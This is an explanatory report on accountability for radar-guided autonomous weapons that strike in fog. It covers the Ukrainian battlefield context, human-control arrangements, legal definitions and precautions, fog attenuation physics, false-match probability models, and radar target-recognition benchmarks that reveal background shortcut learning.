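# Accountability for radar-guided weapons that engage targets in fog

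## How radar-guided weapons engage targets that nobody can see

A radar-guided weapon finds its target by sending out radio waves and reading the echoes. Fog, smoke and cloud can block an ordinary camera's view, but they hinder radar far less, and darkness does not hinder it at all. Millimetre-wave radar is also small enough to fit in the nose of a missile. Some radar-guided weapons need a person to point them at a particular target. Others carry software that compares each echo with a stored description of a type of target, such as a tank or a warship. They attack whatever matches, so in thick fog they can destroy an object that no person has looked at.

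When such a strike goes wrong, three questions come up. Was the target what the weapon's software classed it as? How likely was the error, given the radar, the software and the place? Is the person who launched the weapon accountable, or the commander who gave the order, the company that built the software, or the state? Most of the recorded accidents involve air defence systems with human crews, and how much the machine did by itself varies from case to case, so they are only partly relevant to autonomous weapons.

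### Fog as cover

The war in Ukraine shows why armed forces want weapons that work in fog. Ukrainian units short of infantry rely on camera drones to stop Russian attacks. In November 2025 Russian troops drove into the city of Pokrovsk on light vehicles in thick fog, and the Ukrainian corps defending the city said that the fog had reduced its aerial reconnaissance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones—until fog arrives in Pokrovsk* (2025). A senior Ukrainian officer estimated that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk in rain or fog, and no more than ten in fair weather. The Institute for the Study of War reports his estimate in *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* but cautions that the weather was not a decisive reason for the Russian advance. Dmytro Filatov, the commander of a Ukrainian assault regiment,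 said in Вільне Радіо's *До 30 груп піхоти одночасно* (2026) that the number of Russian assault groups on his part of the front rises fivefold in fog. Both figures are Ukrainian estimates.

Fog obscures the video that pilots use to steer first-person-view drones, which are small attack drones. Most carry simple daylight cameras, and those with thermal cameras cost more and are rarer, as the journalist David Axe explains in *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian Tanks*. On 13 November 2026, fog halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights, according to a war mapper Axe cites in *Росіяни втратили головну перевагу на фронті*, and a Russian column with three tanks moved under cover of the fog. A Ukrainian regiment still hit ten vehicles that day using Dart drones with thermal cameras. The mapper counted 37 foggy days from the winter of 2025–26 to the spring.

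No weapon in these accounts used radar, so they are evidence only of the demand. An army that defends itself with daylight cameras loses much of that defence for several weeks a year, and its enemy can plan for those weeks. Thermal cameras and radar are both remedies, but unlike radar, a thermal camera still gives a person a picture to look at.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a force expects enemy supply trucks on a stretch of road on a foggy morning. It has a missile whose seeker (the sensor and processor that find and track a target) uses radar to search for vehicles.

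People begin making decisions long before the launch. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe the six-phase cycle NATO forces use to choose what to attack. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, a commander turns the political aims into military tasks, and staff develop a list of targets and match a weapon to each one. Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout this cycle, and that those who debate only the weapon overlook most of that control. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes in more detail how targets are filtered. Staff check the quality of the intelligence, review whether each target is lawful, and put some objects on a no-strike list. Before anyone fires, somebody must confirm that the object ahead is the one on the approved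 list.

A weapon that hunts for a type of target changes that last confirmation. People approve the type, and the weapon finds the instance.

In the example, an operator sets the search area (ten kilometres of road) and the target type (military trucks). The operator has the map, the latest intelligence and some idea of whether villagers use the road, and can still call off the attack. But the operator may not know in any detail the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. Engineers may have built this profile years earlier.

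After launch, the operator's information starts to go out of date. If the missile has a data link, the operator may be able to recall or redirect it. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, and without a link nobody can call it back. Meanwhile, the army trucks may turn off the road and a farmer may pull out onto it. Distance makes this worse. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could become a danger to civilians or its own side if it makes an error on the way.

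Over the road, the seeker's radar scans the search area and receives echoes from vehicles, fences, buildings and bare ground. Software compares the echoes with the target profile. In weapons of this kind, Sari notes, a positive match counts both as validation of the target and as approval to attack it. Officers make those decisions separately in the planning cycle, but in the missile a single comparison settles both. The software may also apply a rule for ranking the candidates if several objects match. Without a data link, the operator cannot monitor or stop this process.

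After the missile strikes, somebody has to assess what it hit, which is also part of the NATO cycle. But the fog that hid the trucks also hides the wreck from daylight cameras, and the impact destroys the missile's seeker. Unless the missile transmitted data before impact, the record is limited to the search area, the target type, the time of launch and whatever people later find on the road. If the road is in enemy territory, the enemy may be the first to report who died.

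Weapons that follow this sequence already exist. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target), searches a set area, compares the signals it receives with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. It homes on the emissions of enemy air defence radars and does not form a radar image of the ground. This makes its task easier, because few civilian objects emit such signals, while many resemble an army truck.

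### Detection, classification and identification

People often confuse detection, classification and identification. Detection is knowing that something is there. In the truck example, this means the software has picked out an echo from the background. Classification is knowing what type of thing it is, in this case a truck. Identification is knowing whose truck it is and whether anyone may attack it, which requires knowing that it belongs to an army and not a farmer.

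A radar echo depends on such things as an object's size, shape, material and movement, but not on who owns it. Two trucks from the same factory may return much the same echo even if one carries shells and the other sugar beet. Automatic target recognition, the software that assigns a sensor return to a target class without a person's judgement, therefore only classifies objects. To identify whose they are, somebody has to add context, such as reliable intelligence that only the army is using the road that day.

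Context can help establish whether an object detected by radar is a military target. Sari observes that forces have so far used automated systems mainly against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. When a fast object skims the sea towards a warship, identifying it as a missile nearly settles the question. Identifying an object on a country road as a truck is less conclusive, because the truck could be civilian.

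A UN group of governmental experts has been trying to characterise lethal autonomous weapons, and Sari finds at least five senses of "identification" in its debates, from detection by a sensor to the legal judgement that an object is a military objective. In September 2025 the group discussed a definition that would count classification as identification, because a system would identify a target by scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a profile. The December 2025 draft dropped the definition but kept the verb "identify", which some delegations then welcomed because they thought it strengthened the link with the law protecting civilians. A manufacturer could truthfully claim that its missile "identifies" trucks in the technical sense, and a minister could understand the claim in the legal sense. NATO doctrine sets a higher standard for what it calls positive identification,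 requiring "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective.

### Four arrangements of human control

How much of this matters in a given attack depends on where the person stands. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Effect of fog |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on a camera image | Looks at each target and approves the attack | The person can no longer see the target |
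| Approval of a radar track | Reads position, speed and course on a display and approves the attack | The radar and the approval carry on |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches while the weapon selects and fires, and can stop it | The weapon carries on and the veto remains |
| No intervention after launch | Sets the area and target type, then launches | The weapon carries on |

Many Ukrainian attack drones belong in the first row. A person marks a target on the video image, and the drone can finish the attack if jamming cuts the link, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Nobody can stop such a drone in its last seconds, but a person has already seen its target, which separates it from a missile that nobody can stop and whose target nobody has seen.

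Air defence crews often approve an engagement on the basis of a radar track. Other weapons fire without approval while a crew supervises. The usual example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has had in service since 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, Phalanx goes from search to firing without further input, while the crew watches and stops it if necessary. The Harpy works without intervention after launch, and Brimstone, a British missile with a millimetre-wave seeker, does so in one of its modes.

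Fog removes the camera check from the first arrangement, while the others still work but are harder to check. In fog, the person who approves a track or holds a veto has little except the radar's own output to judge it by, whereas on a clear day a lookout or a pilot might contradict the radar. A commander whose camera drones are useless in fog, and whose unit has radar weapons in store, also has a reason to switch to an arrangement further down the table on the days when checking is hardest.

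### Which of these weapons are autonomous

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after somebody has switched it on, even when a supervisor is able to override it. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if a supervisor can veto its choices or if nobody intervenes after launch, but not if a person must approve each target, whether from a camera image or a radar track.

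The problem with the definition is its breadth. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard" view and point out that it includes weapons that have existed for decades, such as anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radars), missile interceptors and even landmines. They contrast it with "demanding" views that require something closer to agency. For instance, the British defence ministry used to define an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This let it declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, since hardly anything could meet the test. Lundgren and Wood prefer to keep the broad definition as a base and add specifications for each kind of system and purpose. That seems sensible for analysis, but it doesn't solve the diplomats' problem, because a treaty has to specify which weapons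 it covers.

The UN experts have tried to draw the line according to how the target is chosen. Early in 2026 some delegations complained that the draft wording covered existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which forces can use lawfully. The draft of June 2026 excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Whether a radar missile is excluded therefore depends on how it is fired. Sari notes that a missile fired at a target the operator has already chosen selects nothing, but that the same kind of missile comes closer to autonomous selection if the operator widens the settings so that the seeker may take any member of a class within an area. The UN wording thus excludes a missile fired at one truck that the crew has picked out, but probably covers one sent to find any truck on ten kilometres of road. "Group of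 targets" leaves room for argument, since a column of trucks on a known road might be a group that a person has chosen.

Even the classification of Phalanx is disputed. Britain argued in 2018 that such systems detect targets using parameters set by a controller and do not select them by their own reasoning. States have not settled the rules that would follow from any of these definitions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 they gave the experts two more years.

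### Distinction, precautions and responsibility

The existing law of war applies to all these weapons, whatever they are called. Under its duty of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Even in fog, the farmer's truck is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military objective.

Precautions in attack are the steps people must take to respect distinction in practice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel the attack if it proves unlawful. The duty to verify is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Sari notes that this duty is also customary law, so it binds states outside the treaty too.

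A missile that finds its own target complicates both the duty to verify the target and the duty to cancel the attack if necessary. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so it cannot be complete while nobody knows which object that is. If the missile has no link to the operator, the attack cannot be cancelled after launch.

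Responsibility here means that some person or state has to explain what happened and can face punishment or pay compensation for it. When an operator approves a target on a camera image, at least one person has looked and chosen. With the missile over the road, the commander who wanted the trucks stopped, the operator who set the area, and the engineers who built the profile each made part of the decision. Some scholars claim that this division can leave nobody whom a court could fairly blame, which they call an accountability gap. How far the claim holds for a strike in fog depends partly on what each of those people could have known about the weapon's errors before the launch.

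## What radar shows through fog, and how often a match will be wrong

Much of what the commander, the operator and the engineers could know before a launch comes from physics, which limits what a seeker can measure through fog, and from simple probability, which gives the odds that a matching echo comes from the wrong vehicle. Those odds depend as much on the traffic as on the radar.

### How much fog weakens light and radar

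Fog consists of water droplets, typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across. They are larger than a wavelength of visible light and scatter it strongly. A 94 GHz radar has a wavelength of 3.2 mm, some three hundred times the width of a droplet, so its waves lose much less energy passing through fog.

Suppose a fog is so thick that a person can see only 50 metres. Meteorologists relate visibility to the loss of light with a law that Koschmieder established in 1924. The contrast between a dark object and the sky behind it shrinks in proportion to e^(−σx), where x is the distance and σ is the rate at which the air removes light from a beam. Koschmieder assumed that a person can no longer see the object when the contrast falls to 2%. If that happens at 50 metres, light loses about 340 decibels (dB) per kilometre, and every 10 dB divides the power by ten. The World Meteorological Organization's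 *Measurement of Visibility* recommends a threshold of 5% for aviation, which gives a loss of 260 dB per kilometre.

The International Telecommunication Union's formula for the loss of radio signals in fog multiplies the density of liquid water in the air by a factor that depends on frequency and temperature. ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) puts the water in such a fog at about half a gram per cubic metre. At 94 GHz and between 0 and 20 °C, a signal then loses about 2 dB per kilometre. A radar signal crosses the fog twice, so the echo from a truck one kilometre away loses about 4 dB, which leaves it with 40% of the power it would have had without the fog.

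Fog still shortens the radar's range. Echoes weaken steeply with distance even in clear air, and a radar that could just detect a truck at three kilometres on a clear day would detect it at about two in this fog. Rain can be worse. *A 94 GHz Millimeter-Wave Radar System for Remote Vehicle Height Measurement* (Steinmetz, Magori and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss of about 3 dB per kilometre in moderate rain, so rain that a camera can see through for miles may shorten the radar's range more than a fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres.

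*Millimeter Wave High Resolution Radar Accuracy in Fog Conditions* (Golovachev, Etinger and colleagues, 2018) supports the general picture with an indoor experiment. The researchers put a radar and a metal target 18.8 metres apart in a corridor and filled it with artificial fog until visibility fell to half a metre. The echo lost 3 dB, or half its power, and the fog shifted the measured distance by about a millimetre. This was a harsh test of penetration, because the radar worked at 320 to 330 GHz, where fog absorbs more of the signal than at 94 GHz. But finding the target was easy, since the researchers knew where it stood and used that distance to clean up a signal full of reflections from other objects in the corridor.

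The exact figures for a real fog are uncertain. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that Koschmieder's model works only when people can see ordinary objects tens of kilometres away, so 340 dB is a rough estimate. Visibility is also a poor guide to the amount of water in the fog. Under a formula that Golovachev and colleagues cite, half a gram of water per cubic metre gives a visibility of about 80 metres with a hundred droplets per cubic centimetre, and 18 metres with a thousand. Both uncertainties are far too small to close the gap between 2 dB and a few hundred.

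### How fine a picture the radar forms

Radar measures distance by timing the echo. It can separate two surfaces at slightly different distances only if its signal spans a wide enough band of frequencies. The smallest separation it can detect is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. A bandwidth of 500 MHz gives 0.3 metres, which is fine enough to tell a truck's cab from the back of its cargo bed.

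The picture is much coarser from side to side. A radar beam spreads by an angle roughly equal to the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. With a wavelength of 3.2 mm and an antenna 15 cm wide, the beam is about 21 metres across at one kilometre. Each slice of the picture is then 30 cm deep and 21 metres wide, so a truck, the car beside it and a roadside shed can all fall in the same slice. At 200 metres the beam is only about four metres across, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second is then less than a second from impact.

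Signal processing can help the radar tell objects apart, for example by using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. A truck approaching at 10 metres per second shifts a 94 GHz echo by about 6.3 kHz. By collecting the echo for a hundredth of a second, the radar can separate speeds that differ by only 0.16 metres per second. Once the processor has allowed for the missile's own motion, this method can distinguish a moving truck from the shed next to it, but not a parked truck.

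Doppler shifts can also help to measure shape. Steinmetz and colleagues compared the shifts from the roof and wheels of model vehicles between 20 and 46 cm high, and estimated their heights with an average error of 0.6 cm. They used a fixed radar in a laboratory, and have not yet tested the method on a road with other traffic, background reflections and echoes that bounce off several surfaces.

Synthetic-aperture processing combines the echoes a radar collects as it moves, as if a single antenna as long as the path had received them all. To separate details 0.3 metres apart at a distance of one kilometre, a 94 GHz radar has to move about five metres across the line of sight. A missile flying straight at its target hardly moves sideways, so it gets its best images while searching off to one side. A vehicle that moves while the radar is collecting echoes will smear or appear in the wrong place.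 *Linear and Circular UWB Millimeter-Wave and Terahertz Monostatic Near-Field Synthetic Aperture Imaging* reports a resolution of millimetres in the laboratory, at close range and with a signal spanning 75 to 110 GHz.

### What leaves no mark on the echo

Finer radar detail reveals more only about properties that affect the echo, such as an object's distance, speed, size and reflecting shape. These properties may be enough to tell a tank from a truck.

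Ordinary paint is much thinner than the radar's wavelength, so the signal reflects from the metal underneath whatever the paint's colour. The software may therefore be unable to distinguish a green army truck from a white ambulance with a red cross on its roof if both are built on the same chassis. Thin cloth lets most of the signal through, so the radar may detect people standing next to a vehicle but not their uniforms, or a white flag that one of them is waving.

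The law of war relies on such markings, and its rules make some allowance for sensors. Annex I to Additional Protocol I sets out how medical staff and vehicles should be identified. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the amended text as *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996). Under that text, the red cross or red crescent should be visible from as many directions as possible, particularly from the air. Medical units may light the emblem when visibility is poor, and may make it from materials that sensors can recognise. The Annex recommends black primer under the red paint to help infrared instruments. It also seems to allow a pattern of radar reflectors but doesn't define one, so engineers have no standard pattern to program a seeker to recognise.

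Article 9 partly remedies this with electronic signals. Medical aircraft may identify themselves through secondary surveillance radar, in which air traffic controllers send a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Medical transports may also carry standard aviation transponders or maritime search-and-rescue transponders, and the authorities should give each transport a code and notify every party to the conflict. However, the Annex leaves it to the warring parties to set up a similar system for medical vehicles by special agreement, so an ambulance on a foggy road may have no recognised code to send.

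Even if a medical vehicle carried a transponder, a 94 GHz seeker could not receive its signal. Aviation transponders reply at about 1 GHz, so the missile would need another receiver, and software that treats a valid code as a reason not to attack. Identification signals are more useful to people before the launch. Article 8 provides for a radio message that gives a medical convoy's position, its number and type of vehicles, and its intended route. An operator with this message can keep the search area away from the route.

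Under Article 1, the right to protection comes from the Conventions and the Protocol and does not depend on these signals, so an ambulance with a broken transponder is as protected as any other. The farmer has no signal to send, because the Annex provides none for ordinary civilian vehicles.

The software may also have no category for the things it should spare. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) describes a recogniser's performance with a "confusion matrix", a table of how often the software assigns each kind of object to each category. If the software has no template for a kind of non-target, such as ambulances, the row for declaring that kind contains only zeros. The software then classes an ambulance either as one of its targets or as clutter (everything else).

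### Why a good recogniser can be wrong half the time

Suppose a recogniser flags 90% of the military vehicles it encounters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

On a road with 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, the software flags 90 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so 95% of its flags are right. If there are 2,000 civilian vehicles instead, it still flags 90 military vehicles but also flags 100 civilian ones, so only 47% of its flags are right, even though its error rates haven't changed. If fog then doubles the rate at which it flags civilian vehicles, from 5% to 10%, it flags 200 of them and the share of right flags drops to 31%.

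The odds that a flag is right equal the ratio of the two flagging rates (here 90 to 5, or 18) multiplied by the ratio of military to civilian vehicles. Once there are more than eighteen civilian vehicles to each military one, most flags are wrong. For 95% of flags to be right again on the busy road, the engineers would have to cut the false rate from 5% to 0.25%. A commander who doesn't know the mix of traffic therefore can't tell from a manufacturer's claim of 90% accuracy how often a flag will be wrong.

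Losing a few decibels to fog is no reason to expect the false rate to double at short range, although echoes near the limit of the radar's range become harder to classify. Losing the camera could matter more. If an operator on a clear day checked every flag on a video image, rejected 80 of the 100 false ones and kept all the true ones, 82% of the attacks would be on military vehicles. Without the image, the figure would fall to 47%, even if the radar worked as well as it does in clear air.

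Fog can also change the traffic. Farmers may stay at home, and soldiers may choose to move then, as Russian columns did in Ukraine. Both would make a match more likely to be right, but a commander would need evidence that this had happened on the road in question.

### A missile that attacks the first match

These percentages suit a system that classifies everything on the road. A single missile rarely does so, because it attacks the first object its software declares a target, and the attack destroys the missile. Jacques worked out the consequences for a missile searching for one target. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) give the full set of probabilities in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* and credit the basic version to a 2004 chapter by Jacques and Pachter.

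In the model, a missile sweeps once over an area that contains one true target, which is equally likely to be anywhere. Other objects that might fool the software are scattered at random. Let p be the chance that the software recognises the true target when the missile reaches it. Let μ be the expected number of false declarations if the missile searched the whole area without attacking.

To hit the true target, the missile has to reach it without attacking something else first. By the time it has covered a fraction x of the area, the expected number of false declarations is μx. For objects scattered at random, the chance that there have been none at all is e^(−μx). Since the true target is equally likely to lie at any point in the sweep, the next step is to average e^(−μx) over all values of x from 0 to 1, which gives (1 − e^(−μ))/μ. The software must also recognise the target, so:

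chance of hitting the true target = p(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

The missile attacks nothing only if it fails to detect the true target and makes no false declarations, which has probability (1 − p)e^(−μ). Subtracting this and the chance of hitting the true target from 1 gives the chance of hitting the wrong object.

In this model, the invented recogniser has p = 0.9. With a false rate of 5% and an average of twenty civilian vehicles in the search area, μ = 1.

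| Civilian vehicles in the area | μ | Hits the true target | Hits the wrong object | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| 20 | 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 40 | 2 | 39% | 60% | 1% |

The last row also describes twenty vehicles in a fog that doubles the false rate.

These figures assume that the army truck is there. If it has turned off the road before the missile arrives, the chance of hitting the wrong object becomes 1 − e^(−μ), which is 63% with twenty civilian vehicles and about 10% with two. With no true target to end the search, the missile continues until it declares a false one or has searched the whole road. Out-of-date intelligence therefore makes a wrong strike more likely even when the software performs as its makers promised.

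Engineers can reduce false declarations by making the software stricter, but it will then overlook more true targets. Kish and colleagues sought the best setting for an example with one true target and an average of 25 false ones. The chance of a hit peaked at 54% when the software recognised 72% of true targets, with a 32% chance of a wrong attack. Capping the chance of a wrong attack at 20% lowered the chance of a hit only to 48%. Loosening the software beyond the best setting is worse even on military grounds, because the missile would more often attack a false target before reaching the true one. If the software recognised 90% of true targets, the same equations would give a 38% chance of a hit and a 61% chance of a wrong attack.

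The cap matters for accountability because, in this method, the designer or the mission planner sets it. An investigator could ask who chose the number and why, or why nobody set one.

Kish and colleagues also let the software's strictness vary during the flight. Without a cap, the best plan for hitting the target is to accept more doubtful matches towards the end of the search, when little time is left to find a better one. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. In this example, varying the strictness improved the chance of a hit by at most 3.4% over a constant setting. That is a small gain for a missile that becomes less selective the longer it finds nothing, and whose error rate would be harder for an operator to predict.

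### Smaller areas and shorter searches

The expected number of false declarations is the density of objects the software might mistake for a target, multiplied by the chance of mistaking each one and by the area searched. The operator directly controls only the area. If twenty civilian vehicles are spread over ten kilometres of road, an average kilometre has two. An operator who knows which kilometre the army truck is on can cut the chance of a wrong strike from 39% to 5%, and raise the chance of a hit from 57% to 86%, by searching only that kilometre.

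Without that knowledge, a smaller area makes the road safer but doesn't make the missile more accurate. Suppose the truck could be anywhere on the ten kilometres and the operator picks one kilometre at random. The chance of hitting the wrong object and the chance of hitting the truck both fall to about 9%. The missile usually attacks nothing, and when it does attack, it hits the wrong object about half the time.

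In another of Kish and colleagues' examples, intelligence gives the target's position with some error, and the missile spirals outwards from the reported position. They first let it search out to ten standard deviations of that error, far beyond where the target was likely to be. With a constant seeker setting and a 20% cap on wrong attacks, the chance of a hit was only 6%. When the setting could vary, the best solution was in effect to switch the seeker off beyond a certain distance. By the same equations, stopping the search at two standard deviations with a constant setting would give a hit about 54% of the time and still respect the cap.

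Searching for longer raises the risk of a false match much as searching a larger area does. A missile that flies for longer covers more ground, and a loitering munition that circles over one stretch of road keeps meeting new traffic. If forty civilian vehicles pass below it each hour, a false rate of 5% produces an average of two false declarations an hour. If no army truck appears, there is a 63% chance that the munition will have attacked a civilian vehicle within half an hour. Legal limits on area and duration would reduce the risk to civilians, although they can't make up for poor intelligence.

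The rate of false attacks depends on where a munition searches as well as the size of the area. Jacques points out that a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. A manufacturer therefore cannot state a rate for the weapon alone, and a commander cannot assume that a rate measured on a desert test range will hold in a village. In earlier analyses, Jacques found that this rate was the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed.

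### Where the model is too simple

Jacques compared his equations with a computer simulation, and the results agreed to within about 6%. The comparison checks the algebra but doesn't test most of the model's assumptions, because the simulation shared them. Several of those assumptions are doubtful for a real road.

Traffic comes in clusters, for instance. Suppose μ is 2 on the half of mornings when there is a market and zero on the rest. The average chance of a wrong strike is then 30%, lower than the 39% for a steady μ of 1, but on market days it is 60%. A commander who saw only the average over many launches would miss the higher risk on market days, which anyone living in the village could explain.

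Errors also tend to repeat. If the software mistakes one farm truck for an army truck, it will probably do the same with the next truck of that model. In an example from Jacques with several types of non-target, a munition has on average a 10% chance of falsely declaring one a target when it meets it. After one munition has made that mistake, the chance that another will repeat it on the same object rises to 14.5%. This makes one missile less useful as a check on another. In his simulation, requiring two munitions to agree before attacking raised the chance of mission success from 20% to 49% where false declarations were common, and lowered it from 72% to 70% where they were rare. The simulation treated the two munitions' errors as independent, so the check would help less if two identical seekers looked at the same truck from the same direction.

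In some situations, the attacker would do better than the model predicts. If the enemy sends a column, a missile is more likely to find a true target before a false one. With an average of five true targets among fifty false ones, Kish and colleagues' best setting gave a 79% chance of a hit and a 16% chance of a wrong attack. A seeker that surveys the whole area before choosing the closest match may also do better than one that attacks the first match it finds. The 39% in the table includes attacks on objects such as boulders, wrecks and decoys, so it is not the chance of killing a civilian.

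The inputs may be the weakest part. Kish and colleagues write that planners can get all of them from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle. But an order of battle lists only enemy units, so somebody has to find out separately how many farm trucks use a road at seven in the morning, and whether they still use it in fog. Somebody also has to test how often the software mistakes those trucks for military ones, using vehicles and conditions like those on the road.

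## Tests of automatic target recognition by radar

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how well software recognises vehicles in radar images, and their published scores range from 99% to below 20%. The score depends mostly on how closely the test images resemble the software's training images. In most public tests, the software receives a small radar image of one vehicle and picks its type from a fixed list. These tests do not measure how often the software would mistake a farm truck, a shed or a boulder for a target, which a commander needs to know.

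### Ten vehicles on grass

The best-known collection of images is MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. An aircraft with a synthetic-aperture radar recorded parked vehicles from all sides, at a wavelength of about 3 cm and a resolution of 0.3 metres. The ten types in the standard test are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, six other armoured vehicles, a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer.

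*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 14,557 images in the MSTAR dataset and estimates that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that new collections are rare because flying a radar over vehicles costs far more than photographing them.

In the standard MSTAR test, software learns from radar images taken at a depression angle of 17° (17° below the horizontal) and then classifies images taken at 15°. Modern networks classify about 99% of them correctly.

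Scores fall as the difference in angle between training and test images grows. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) trained a network on images taken at 17°, and it correctly classified about 94% of those taken at 30°. The 30° test is easier than the standard one in one respect, because only four of the ten target types have images at that angle (Dong, Han and colleagues, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, 2023).

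Changes to the vehicle itself seem to matter less. The network that scored 94% at 30° classified 98% of images correctly when the vehicles had a different configuration from those in the training images. Changing the surroundings does more damage. When Geng and colleagues replaced the ground around the test vehicles with other ground, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, according to Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

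### Recognition without the vehicle

The surroundings matter because the software partly learns to recognise the ground. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several methods scored well on MSTAR by using the ground around each vehicle, which was the same in the training and test images. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues also warned in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017) that some methods classified the images well even with the vehicles hidden.

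Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network, blanking out the middle of every training and test image to remove the vehicle and leave a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A second network, given only the vehicle and the ground next to it, scored 98.5%. The vehicle alone therefore contains enough information for a high score, but a score of 99% on whole images doesn't show how much of that information the network used.

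Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated how much eight networks relied on each part of the image. They divided the images into vehicle, radar shadow and background, and replaced these regions with noise in every combination. They then calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the amount it added to the score for the correct vehicle type, averaged over every order of restoring the regions. The background's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50% across the networks, and their accuracy on test images ranged from 93% to 98%. The network that relied most on the background was also the most accurate, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked it.

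Background brightness was one clue. The contrast between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type, and Li and colleagues found nearly the same differences in the training and test images. The vehicles may have stood on grass of different heights or moisture levels, but the collection details that could confirm this are not public.

Estimates of the effect depend on the method. In a later study, Belloni and colleagues blanked out the ground in the test images only, and a network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. The drop may exaggerate the network's reliance on the ground, because it had not been trained on partly blank images. Shaya avoided the problem by training and testing on images with the same parts missing.

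A network that relies on the background could miss a tank because it stands on asphalt, or classify a tractor as a tank because the surrounding field resembles the one in the training images.

### Forty civilian vehicles in five landscapes

Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses, trucks and tractors, in a city, a factory site, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. The images were taken at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° and have a resolution of 12 to 15 cm. The team reports 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

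When Liu and colleagues split the images at random, so that the training and test sets covered the same landscapes, the best network reached 96% accuracy. They then trained networks only on images from sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from the city, the factory site and the woodland. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 34%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on this collection:

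| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar landscapes | ATRNet-STAR, new landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The background alone was enough for the network to identify most vehicles in familiar landscapes, but it caused errors in new ones, where the network did better with most of the background blanked out. Even then the network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so the background accounts for only part of the loss of accuracy. Buildings and trees also change the image of the vehicle itself, by blocking some of its echo or adding their own. The blanking was also incomplete, because Shaya left visible a square 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle's outline was about 45, so roughly two-thirds of the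 visible area was still ground.

These scores may understate how well the software would work in a weapon. The test counts confusing two makes of small car as an error, just as it does confusing a car with a truck, but a weapon searching for trucks would not need to tell small cars apart. However, an army truck and a farmer's truck can be as alike as two models in this collection, and a weapon that confused them could kill the farmer.

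SARATR-X, a foundation model that learned from about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more than Shaya's ordinary network and scored only 17% in the new landscapes. Researchers had hoped for better results from foundation models, which are large networks that first learn from many unlabelled images and then adapt to a particular task.

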